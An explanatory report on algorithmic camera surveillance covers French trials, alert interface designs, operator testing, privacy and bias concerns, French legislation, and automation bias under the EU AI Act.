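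### Missed events and ordinary watching

The French figures can be used to estimate precision but not sensitivity. In *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi du 19 mai*, an assessment for the French Senate, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) report that SNCF had planned to measure sensitivity but lacked the time and the right conditions. The other users did not report any such tests to them.

SNCF compared its alerts with incidents that staff had reported and found none that the software should have detected but had missed. This was only mildly reassuring, since staff may have overlooked the same events as the software. The software gave no warning of serious crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July because, SNCF found, none of the cameras set to detect crowding could have captured it.

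At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols entering its zone. When the Comité d'évaluation asked, the police confirmed that no other patrols had entered. Two detections out of two are consistent with the software detecting anywhere from about 20% to 100% of such entries.

The French users also didn't establish what operators would have detected without alerts. RATP said the software alerted its staff to people on the tracks whom they would not normally have known about. This is plausible, since no one can watch 14,000 cameras, but it's an impression rather than a count. A fair comparison would need similar cameras and periods with and without alerts, and the same number of staff on the ground. Without one, the trial can't show how many extra events the software helped operators detect, or whether those who came to depend on it noticed fewer events on their own.

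Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it, and favoured a longer trial. They noted that all the users wanted to continue and argued that the number of interventions should not be the only measure of success. This argument is reasonable because a quick check that rules out danger can be useful. But a longer trial that counted only alerts would leave the same gap in the evidence.

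The committee had wanted staff to act out events such as leaving a bag or entering a forbidden area. Such a test need not take long. If staff staged 50 intrusions on different cameras and the software detected 45, its sensitivity for intrusions like those would probably be between 78% and 97%. Operators who received no alerts and didn't know when the intrusions would happen could watch the same cameras to provide the missing comparison.

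## Interface designs that keep operators looking

The French users added alerts to their existing camera systems, but researchers have tried to combine alerts and live pictures more closely. Some designs help operators judge what the software has flagged. Others prompt operators to look at cameras the software has not flagged, where they might notice events it missed.

### Gathering alerts in the middle of the wall

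Drawing a red box on the live picture wherever the software detects something is the easiest way to add alerts to a video wall, but when boxes appear all over a large wall, an operator checking one can easily miss the next. In *Hotspot*, Nguyen, Feng and Liu (2015) describe a display that copies every flagged picture into a small area at the centre of the screen. The originals stay in their usual places around it, because operators learn which part of a building each position shows. Each copy dims over two seconds after the detection ends, so it doesn't flicker if the software briefly loses somebody behind a tree. It has the same coloured number as its original and appears as near to it as possible, so the operator can find the larger original and follow a suspect from there.

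Nguyen and colleagues compared Hotspot with a wall that had red boxes and with a plain wall. Fourteen people with no surveillance experience watched 16 animated street junctions, shown from above, and had to click on a scene when somebody dropped a bag, walked on the grass or appeared in a black suit and hat. The researchers simulated the detector so they could control its errors in each two-minute test.

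| Test | Real events | Real events flagged | False alerts | Events detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, less sensitive software | 42 | 18 | 9 | No clear difference between Hotspot and red boxes |
| Busy, more sensitive software | 42 | 39 | 27 | Hotspot 59%, red boxes 52% (could be chance) |
| Quiet, less sensitive software | 18 | 6 | 3 | No clear difference |
| Quiet, more sensitive software | 18 | 18 | 12 | Hotspot 86%, red boxes 68% |

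People did better with either kind of alert than with the plain wall in all four tests. Hotspot clearly beat red boxes only in the last test, where the software flagged every real event and people didn't need to check the outer pictures for missed ones. Nguyen and colleagues report a single detection rate for flagged and unflagged events, so their results don't show whether the centre of the screen drew attention away from the rest.

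Even with Hotspot, people missed much of what the software found. In the second test, it flagged 39 events, but people detected only about 25 in total, so they missed at least 14 of the flagged events. Alerts came about every two seconds, much faster than in most control rooms, but about 60% of them were correct, compared with 2.2% at the looser threshold in the 200-camera example. The researchers excluded two participants because about a fifth of their clicks were wrong. These two may have been the people whom false alerts confused most.

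Hotspot also leaves less screen space for each picture. The originals around the edge had about a quarter less area than the pictures on the plain wall, and the copies in the centre had only a fifth of the area, which may be too small for operators to tell a phone from a knife. A town with 550 cameras could not fit all the originals around the edge.

Hodgetts and colleagues describe a design that instead shows one camera at a time. Operators flip through the cameras like album covers, with the next ones partly visible behind. The designers argue that people take in scenes one after another anyway, which fits how the two operators in Dundee worked. A hybrid version also keeps the other pictures in view. These designs are still proposals, and little research has examined how display design affects detection.

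### Graded alerts

A graded alert shows how likely the event is to be real, for example with red for probable and yellow for possible. Dadashi and colleagues found that reliable confidence information reduced operators' workload, and experiments with alarms have tested whether grades also improve decisions.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), 44 students did arithmetic while deciding whether to repair containers in a simulated chemical plant. The students could not check the alarms. Three systems each flagged 68 out of 100 containers, of which about 29 were faulty. The systems differed only in how many grades of alert they used.

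| | One grade | Two grades | Three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to red alerts | 38 of 68 (43% true) | 16 of 16 (88% true) | 16 of 16 (88% true) |
| Responses to amber alerts | – | – | 12 of 18 (50% true) |
| Responses to yellow alerts | – | 12 of 52 (29% true) | 1 of 34 (18% true) |
| Unnecessary repairs (calculated) | about 22 | about 11 | about 9 |

The last row is based on the assumption that students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour. With more grades, students made fewer wrong decisions, mainly because they repaired fewer good containers. The number of faulty containers they missed did not fall significantly, which is disappointing if grades are meant to help operators catch more events.

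Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students using the three-grade system ignored nearly all the yellow alerts, and so may have been treating it as an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this by adding such an alarm to the comparison. People using it missed the fewest events overall, even though the alarm itself missed more than the other systems. If people can't check alerts, they may ignore so many doubtful ones that the extra sensitivity is wasted.

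Camera operators can check an alert by watching a clip. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested alarms with and without the option to check them. Checking improved decisions with both ordinary and graded alarms. It also made people worse at their other task with ordinary alarms, but not with graded ones, probably because people knew which alerts were worth checking. However, *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* reports that graded alarms had no advantage over ordinary ones when checking became more demanding.

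The 200-camera room could mark alerts red if they pass the stricter threshold and yellow if they pass only the looser one. An average shift would bring about 19 red alerts, 2.8 of them real, and 145 yellow alerts, 0.8 of them real, or one in 180. Operators who treated yellow alerts as the students did would skip nearly all of them and detect little more than they would with the stricter threshold alone. Using the grade to order the queue would be better, because operators would check red alerts first and get to the yellow ones when they have time.

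### Earlier footage and nearby cameras

A clip that starts well before the alert may show an operator who left a bag, which a grade or colour cannot do. Buttons beside the clip can also open neighbouring cameras, but somebody first has to list which cameras are next to each other, and update the list when a camera moves. Nguyen and colleagues mention an earlier tool, the SMV player, that groups pictures from neighbouring cameras so an operator can follow a person from one picture to another. Unlike route reconstruction, this relies on the operator to recognise the person.

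The evidence that this would improve decisions is mostly indirect and comes from the experiments in which people could check alarms. SNCF's operators could open other cameras from an alert, but the trial did not measure how often doing so changed their decisions.

The main drawback of showing earlier footage is the time it takes to watch. In the 200-camera room, 164 clips of 15 seconds take 41 minutes to watch. Starting every clip 45 seconds earlier would raise this to 2 hours and 44 minutes. If operators opened the earlier footage only for the one alert in five that puzzled them, the total would be about 66 minutes. An optional button would therefore add much less viewing time than longer clips, but an operator who sees nothing odd in a clip won't press it.

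Operators also need a way to catch up after a telephone call. Hodgetts and colleagues describe a military tool that lists every change on a radar display so that people can find what they missed during an interruption. The list includes all changes, so it quickly becomes cluttered and may create more work than having no tool. A list of camera alerts would have the same problem if most of the alerts were false.

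These additions all start from an alert. An operator who opens the camera beside an abandoned bag may notice a pickpocket there, but has no reason to open a camera at the other end of the station.

### Reminders about neglected cameras

Scantracker, the eye-tracking tool that Marois and colleagues tested at Quebec City airport, cues operators to look elsewhere. Yellow chevrons flash around a camera they have neglected. If they stare at one camera for too long, an orange bar moves slowly around its picture. When their eye movements suggest that they are becoming less vigilant, a small image of a clipboard and a cup of coffee prompts them to close their eyes for ten seconds.

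An earlier version changed how people scanned the screens in a simulation of surveillance at a major event. According to Marois and colleagues, the simulation included incidents such as fires and fights, and had eight cameras, six of which could be shown at once. People who received notifications spent less time on visual search than people without them, but did not detect more incidents. Tremblay, Lafond and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Gaze-aware cognitive assistant for multiscreen surveillance* that they still had to work out how often to warn people and in what form.

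More regular scanning may add few detections if events are short. If an operator looks briefly at a camera every *T* seconds and an event lasts *L* seconds, the chance that a look coincides with the event is about *L*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. With a look every ten minutes, a 30-second assault has a 5% chance of coinciding with a look, while a bag left for ten minutes is almost certain to. To look at each of the airport's 60 cameras every ten minutes, an operator must already check a different camera every ten seconds for the whole shift, while also handling the telephone and the reports. Looking twice as often would double the chance of seeing the assault, but the operator would have to check a different camera every five seconds.

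A similar tool, EyeFrame, did improve performance in another task. Marois and colleagues describe how it put red frames around the most neglected map panels while people supervised four to ten semi-autonomous search-and-rescue agents. People rescued more targets with it, especially when supervising more than six agents. They were more actively involved than camera operators, since they were directing the agents.

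Four of the ten operators in the airport study used Scantracker. Workload did not differ clearly between the two groups. On a scale of 1 to 10, the users rated the usefulness of the reminders about neglected cameras at 4.0 on average, the vigilance prompts at 3.6 and the warnings about staring at 2.3. Participants in an earlier laboratory study had given scores between 5.0 and 7.0. One airport operator said the reminders made them more conscious of the cameras, but another found it harder to concentrate on clerical work while waiting for the next notification. The headset was heavy, its tinted visor made a telephone display hard to read, and a menu that appeared when one operator looked down at the keyboard sometimes switched the reminders off.

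The scores are a weak guide to what other operators would think, because two of the four users provided nine of the 13 sessions with Scantracker. Marois and colleagues also could not assign people to groups at random, because the assignment depended on their shifts.

The study also could not measure detection. Its 25 sessions, with and without the tool, totaled about 26 hours. At the estimated rate of one critical incident per operator every four days, or 32 working hours, the researchers could expect less than one incident across both groups. They could not stage any because, for security reasons, they could not intervene in real surveillance. If an operator had missed a real incident, the miss might have gone unnoticed.

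Gaze-aware tools need live video on display, so they can't help in a room that shows only alerts and clips. They can measure how long each camera goes unwatched, which would help a control room decide which feeds to leave on the video wall. But managers could use the same records to monitor the operators.

### Thresholds that adapt to the operator

Zhou and Liao propose adjusting the software instead, by lowering the alert threshold for people whose brain signals suggest they are bad at spotting hazards. They divided 70 construction workers into high, medium and low performers and trained a classifier to identify each worker's group from a recording of brain activity. It was right 66% to 70% of the time, depending on the type of hazard. Zhou and Liao compare this with the one-in-three accuracy of random guessing, but if one group was much larger than the others, always guessing that group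 would also beat one in three.

Each worker belonged to the same group throughout the experiment, so the classifier learned differences between people. A control room would need it to detect changes within one person, such as an operator's loss of alertness between midnight and 4 a.m. An ordinary test could identify consistently weak performers without a 32-electrode cap.

Adapting the software's help to an operator's measured performance may be more practical. Zhou and Liao cite a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, in which software helped people recognise targets based on how well they were detecting changes. These people had a lower workload and better situation awareness than people who had the help all the time or not at all. Performance is harder to score in a control room because nobody knows in advance which events an operator should report.

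### Planted test events

At airports, threat image projection software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007), in *Threat image projection in CCTV*, proposed doing the same with cameras. Software would superimpose a threat on the live picture at random times during a normal shift, and managers would see how operators responded. In earlier tests, participants watched filmed footage and knew they were being tested, so they probably concentrated harder than usual.

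Planted events could also improve detection by weakening the rare-target effect. But Hodgetts and colleagues warn that a method that works on still X-rays may not work on moving street scenes.

Donald tested planted images on the same 73 people who watched the 90-minute surveillance video described earlier. One group saw no planted images, another saw generic ones, and a third saw images closely related to the behaviours they had to detect. There were signs that the images made people more alert, but the people who saw them did not detect significantly more of the real target behaviours. Donald attributes this partly to the design of the images and partly to the complexity of moving scenes.

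Realism is another problem. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that some of the images airports use look artificial, which could make the method less effective. Live video is harder to fake because a planted suitcase needs the right shadow and has to be hidden when people walk in front of it.

An alert-driven interface could avoid much of this by adding old clips of real events to the queue. Suppose the 200-camera room added 16 such clips to the 164 alerts in each shift. Watching them would take four minutes, and the share of clips showing a real event, old or new, would rise from 2.2% to about 11%. If the baggage-screening figures applied, operators would miss about 16% of real events instead of 25%, and would recognise about 3.0 per shift instead of 2.7. After six shifts, an operator working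 alone would have seen nearly 100 of the old clips. Someone who recognised 80 out of 100 would probably have a true recognition rate between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to spot a serious problem.

An interface that shows operators test clips would have to identify each one as a test as soon as the operator responded, before anybody sent a guard. The clips would also have to match the current weather and time of day, or operators would learn to recognise them. The worst outcome would be that an operator mistakes a real assault for a test and is slow to call for help.

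### Sampling footage without alerts

Planted clips test the operator but do not show what the software misses. To measure that, a control room could add random clips from footage that produced no alert. These would look like any others in the queue, so operators would not know that the software had found nothing in them. None of the trials or experiments described so far tried this.

Suppose operators watch *n* clips drawn at random from *N* unflagged ones and correctly report an event in *k* of them. If planted clips show that they recognise a share *h* of events, the estimated number of unflagged clips that contain an event is

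*M* = *Nk* / (*nh*).

Checking random clips works badly for rare events. At the looser threshold, the software in the 200-camera room misses an average of 0.4 listed events per shift. If each lasts a minute, they appear in fewer than two of the shift's 384,000 clips on average. An operator who spent 25 minutes of every shift on 100 random clips would see a missed event about once every 2,400 shifts.

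Sampling clips that almost triggered an alert would be much more efficient. With the stricter threshold, the software would withhold about 145 detections per shift that would have passed the looser one. Watching a random 15 of these would take less than four minutes and show a real event about once every 12 shifts. With three shifts a day, staff would see about 90 real events a year, each representing roughly ten that the software withheld. Staff could then judge whether the threshold was too strict. The sample would not include events that the software scored very low or had no rule for.

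Random clips from all unflagged footage are better for finding long-lasting problems that are not on the software's list. If ten such problems occur per shift and each is visible on one camera for half an hour, they appear in about 1,200 clips. An operator who watched 100 random clips per shift would see one of these problems about every three shifts. Those 100 clips are less than 0.03% of the footage, so they cannot replace a general view. But if the clips are only a minute old, an operator who notices somebody lying on the ground can still send help.

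## Whether human checking protects the people filmed

Reviewing random clips would help a control room find missed events, but it would also show operators people who had done nothing to trigger an alert, some of whom would rather not be watched. The ADDPRIV team presented its alert-only screen as a way to protect travellers' privacy, because operators would see fewer of them. Supporters of alerts often add that a person checks each one before anybody acts on it, which should reduce how many people guards or police stop by mistake.

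### The privacy case for showing operators less

At the looser threshold in the 200-camera example, any given moment of a person's walk through town would be nearly 190 times less likely to appear on an operator's screen than with a wall of 16 pictures.

Norris and Armstrong spent almost 600 hours in three British control rooms for *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999) and recorded whom operators targeted. Operators had no obvious reason for watching 68% of the Black people they targeted, compared with 35% of the white people. The figure was 65% for teenagers and 21% for people over 30. For about one in ten of the women targeted, the operators' reasons appeared to be voyeuristic. The findings are old. They also depend on what the observers considered an obvious reason, though that would not easily explain such wide gaps.

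Operators who see only alerts and clips can't zoom in on a woman in the street or follow a teenager because he looks out of place. This protects the people filmed, but it also rules out watching that could help them. The operator in Baillie's study who noticed an upset girl and tracked her on camera used the same freedom as the operators who watched people out of prejudice or boredom, and an interface can't easily block the harmful use without blocking the helpful one.

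People who do appear in a clip may also be worse off than people on a video wall. Someone on the wall is usually one figure among dozens, whereas someone in a false alert gets an operator's full attention and a label such as "intruder". With three shifts a day, the looser threshold would produce about 175,000 false alerts a year. Some would show only pigeons or shadows, but many would show people who have done nothing wrong.

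### Whether analysis counts as watching

An operator with a video wall ignores most of the people in view, while software that selects clips has to analyse all of them, on every camera, for the whole shift. Whether people have more privacy as a result depends on what privacy is. If they lose it when another person looks at them, an alert-driven interface protects nearly everyone, because a program that draws a box around a passer-by and discards it a second later doesn't recognise her as a neighbour or gossip about her. If people lose privacy when somebody gains the power to find out what they are doing, the software reduces the privacy of everyone on camera, because its users can change what it looks for without installing anything in the street.

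La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, makes a related objection in its assessment *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). It accuses French politicians of a strategy of "small steps", allowing algorithmic surveillance as an experiment for the 2024 Olympics and then extending it twice. Both extensions did happen, and the second also added new kinds of site. But they don't prove that more intrusive uses will follow, and both kept the experiment's ban on facial recognition.

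Macnish (2012), in *Unblinking eyes*, compared the ethics of manual, fully automated and partly automated camera surveillance. He argued that full automation isn't necessarily better at handling large amounts of footage, avoiding prejudice or reducing errors. He preferred to combine software with a human operator, generally with more automation rather than less, because automation can benefit the privacy of the people filmed. He also thought that the distance it puts between operators and those people could do both good and harm. An operator who never sees the regulars on a high street has less chance to develop a grudge against them, but also less reason to worry about them.

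Macnish added the condition that automation should not make surveillance less effective. Removing the operators' general view often does make it less effective for events the software is not set to detect. His argument therefore supports adding software to a control room more clearly than it supports showing operators only alerts.

### Bias in the choice of events

Software can apply the same rule to everyone and still produce unequal results. If a rule flags anybody who stays in a station entrance for more than 20 minutes, a homeless man who shelters there may trigger alerts all day, while commuters walk through in two minutes. Poor people will make up a large share of those flagged. Detection errors can also affect some groups more than others, as in the French trial, when software classified homeless people sitting still as abandoned objects.

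Whoever chooses which cameras run the software also decides who can be flagged. If a town runs it only in a poor district, every alert will concern somebody in that district, however accurate the detector is.

Operators' prejudice can still affect what happens after an alert. If they accept 5% of false alerts about people in suits and 15% of those about young men in hooded tops, the young men will face three times as many mistaken interventions per false alert. The human check would then introduce bias even if the software treated both groups equally.

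Even so, a fixed rule has the advantage that a station's staff can test it before using it. They can ask people of different ages and ethnic backgrounds to act out the same behaviour, then compare the alerts. Nobody can test an operator's private reasons for moving a camera in this way.

### Contesting the selection

An alert also leaves a record. If a guard stops a traveller over an abandoned bag, the log should contain the rule, the time and the clip. Most travellers could learn less than that about an operator's decision to zoom in on them. But a record helps people only if they know the software exists and can find out how it selected them. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the French experiment did not infringe civil liberties in its design or in practice, but also found that the public was not well enough informed. The committee received very few comments from the public and found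 this puzzling.

Authorities may also keep the criteria secret. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), the final text of a bill known as RIPOST, includes a separate three-year experiment with number-plate readers. Software would look for vehicle movements that may reveal organised crime or theft, using criteria set by an unpublished decree. An alert alone could not justify a decision about an individual, but a driver who wanted to challenge the criteria could not read them.

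### Conditions in French law

French law, as set out in the Sénat text, allows algorithmic analysis of surveillance footage only to prevent terrorism or serious harm to people. The mayor of Aulnay could not use this provision to look for people who dump rubbish. The software may only detect preset events in real time and report them so that the security services can respond.

An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale reuses the safeguards of the 2023 Olympics law for a proposed trial in shops. They include these conditions:

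- The software uses no facial recognition and processes no biometric data, meaning data from physical or behavioural traits such as a face or a way of walking.
- It makes no automatic link to other sets of personal data.
- Its only output is an alert about an event it was programmed to detect.
- An alert cannot by itself justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution.
- The people who operate the software keep it under their control at all times.

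A parliamentary committee working on the 2023 law also adopted an amendment requiring designers to include human control and risk management that could prevent and correct bias (Vuilletet (2023), in *Amendement n° CL454*).

These conditions rule out a system that issues a fine or sends a patrol without human involvement. They don't specify how long operators must look, what other evidence they need or how often they should disagree. An operator who accepts every alert after a one-second glance could appear to satisfy them. In a Senate debate in May 2026, the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, described the software as mere assistance for human operators facing many screens, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. That describes its legal role accurately, but whether operators treat it as assistance depends on their workload and on how much they can see besides the alert.

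### The extension to 2030

The 2023 law allowed the experiment until 31 March 2025. A first extension moved the end to 31 December 2027, and the RIPOST law of 18 August 2026 moved it to 31 December 2030. The Sénat text, which senators adopted on 21 July, contains the new date and extends the experiment to buildings and public places that face a particular risk, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The experiment previously covered only sporting, recreational and cultural events, their surroundings and the transport serving them.

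The bill would have let the authorities use the software at permanently exposed sites for as long as they had permission to run the cameras. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) reports that the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws before they take effect, limited this to renewable three-month periods. La Quadrature du Net points out that the authorities can keep renewing permission while the threat lasts, so use could become almost permanent. That's possible, but the authorities must at least justify the threat again at each renewal.

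The interior minister must decide which sites qualify, and lawyers were still waiting for the list in early October. Başhoruz (2026) reports in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* that the transport minister has named the Gare du Nord, Marseille Saint-Charles station and airports as possible sites. People passing through these stations would have little practical choice about being filmed.

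### The Nice ruling

Sending an alert to a person doesn't make the automated analysis behind it lawful. The city of Nice wanted software that would continuously check cameras outside schools for illegally parked vehicles and alert the municipal police. In May 2025 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, issued an opinion that current law did not permit this. Nice asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the opinion.

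In *Municipality of Nice* (30 January 2026), the Conseil d'État rejected the city's case. French law expressly allows authorities to put cameras on public roads, but the judges held that this permission does not cover systematic automated analysis of the images. No other law authorised Nice's system. The ruling is relevant to the dispute about whether analysis counts as watching, because the judges required a legal basis for the analysis itself, even though it only produced alerts about parked cars.

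The August law left this reasoning intact. It prolonged the 2023 law's exception for certain events and extended it to new kinds of site. Separate rules allow investigators to run software on recorded footage in criminal inquiries, according to a report from the Assemblée nationale.

### When users ignore the limits

Legal limits protect people only if users follow them. Clubic cites an inspection report confirming that French police used the video analysis software Briefcam outside the legal framework from 2015 to 2023. Officers have also used their work phones to compare faces with a police database during identity checks, which the law forbids. A judge acquitted eight protesters after police had used this method illegally and the software had misidentified some of them. The officers were the human check on the software's matches, but the protesters still needed a court to review the case.

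In France, 2,000 to 3,000 shops already use software to detect theft, according to Paul Midy, the member of parliament who wants to legalise it (Boursorama, *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol*). The software alerts the shopkeeper when, for example, somebody slips a product into a bag. A Paris pharmacist who pays €200 a month for the service said it saved €4,000 a year in stolen goods, as well as the cost of a guard.

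In that arrangement, the shopkeeper who checks the alert would also lose money if it were true. Shopkeepers have some reason to be careful, since a false accusation can drive a customer away, but they are hardly neutral reviewers. Midy's bill would have left training requirements for people who see the alerts to a decree. The lower house approved the bill in February 2026, but a joint committee of both houses kept his proposal out of the RIPOST law, so the shops still lack legal permission.

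### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act deals more directly with the quality of the human check. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names.

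These duties do not yet apply. They were due to cover most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act gives the duty only to the provider, although the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the software, can also reduce automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls staffing, workload and much of the training. A provider can remove a misleading red box, but it can't reduce the workload of an operator who is too busy answering the telephone to check a clip. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority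 and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the two articles together.

They also warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to issue a notice. The flight experiment suggests that a notice would achieve little. Proposals for addressing other biases in American courts include slowing decisions down, simplifying tasks and keeping records that may reveal a pattern. Slowing decisions down would be hard when operators face a long queue of alerts, because a few extra seconds on each can create a backlog.

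The only warning in Article 14 is against trusting the software too much. A provider could respond by encouraging operators to reject more alerts, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that such overcorrection can also violate people's rights. Because cameras film victims as well as suspects, an operator who distrusts every weapon alert in order to protect students whose crisp packets are mistaken for guns would also fail to protect students facing a real gun.

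### Why the bias is hard to prove

Awareness is a state of mind, so a regulator can't inspect it directly. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider doesn't fulfil its duty merely by giving operators the means to be aware, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their view, evidence that automation bias occurred could show that the provider or deployer had failed.

A single mistake can rarely show whether an alert influenced the operator. An operator who reports an umbrella as a rifle may have trusted the alert too much, or may have misjudged a blurred picture and would have done so without the alert. Telling these apart requires data on many decisions. Suppose operators wrongly report 10% of harmless clips without an alert and 15% of comparable clips with one. A test would need about 700 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large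 control room could collect that many by planting test clips, but a person stopped by the police could not.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could examine what the provider told operators about the bias and check the logged times for lapses of attention. Fast decisions would still be ambiguous, because an attentive operator can dismiss an obvious false alarm, such as a pigeon, within a second.

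There may also be no agreed right answer against which to judge the operator's decision. It is easier to settle whether somebody was on a railway track than whether a guard had good reason to question them. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider sees a sign of unfairness when the selection rate for women is below 80% of the rate for men. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, but the employer may still consider the process fair. A control room would face the same difficulty if it sent guards to check on some groups more often than others.

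They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on automation bias. Ideally, each oversight arrangement would have to be tested, but they doubt that lawmakers would impose that cost on every high-risk system.

### Whether alert software is high-risk

Article 14 may not apply to much alert software. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including remote biometric identification and police software that profiles people or assesses their risk of offending. Software that detects an abandoned bag or a person on a railway track without using biometric data doesn't clearly fit any of these. The city of Nice argued that its parking software was not high-risk, and the Conseil d'État decided the case without ruling on that argument. Software that tries to infer criminal intent from a person's behaviour would be harder to exclude from the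 list.

A use on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if the provider judges that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of several further conditions. One condition covers software that only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment, so a supplier of alerts might well cite the operator's check to avoid the rules meant to make that check effective. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers decide for themselves whether a use is exempt, with no prior review by an authority, and that people may over-rely on software meant only to support them.

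Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, offers a possible alternative. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the automated result had been decisive, even though a person at the bank could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even when the provider and deployer have met the AI Act's oversight requirements.

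If this were applied to cameras, what operators actually do would matter more than their job description. RATP's staff passed on only 14 of 2,085 alerts, so they were clearly making their own decisions. A security company whose operators forwarded every alert would find it harder to argue that a person had decided, at least if the result was as serious as a search. Police use mostly falls under a separate EU directive with a similar rule. Under either rule, the person filmed would still have difficulty proving how the operator had reached the decision.
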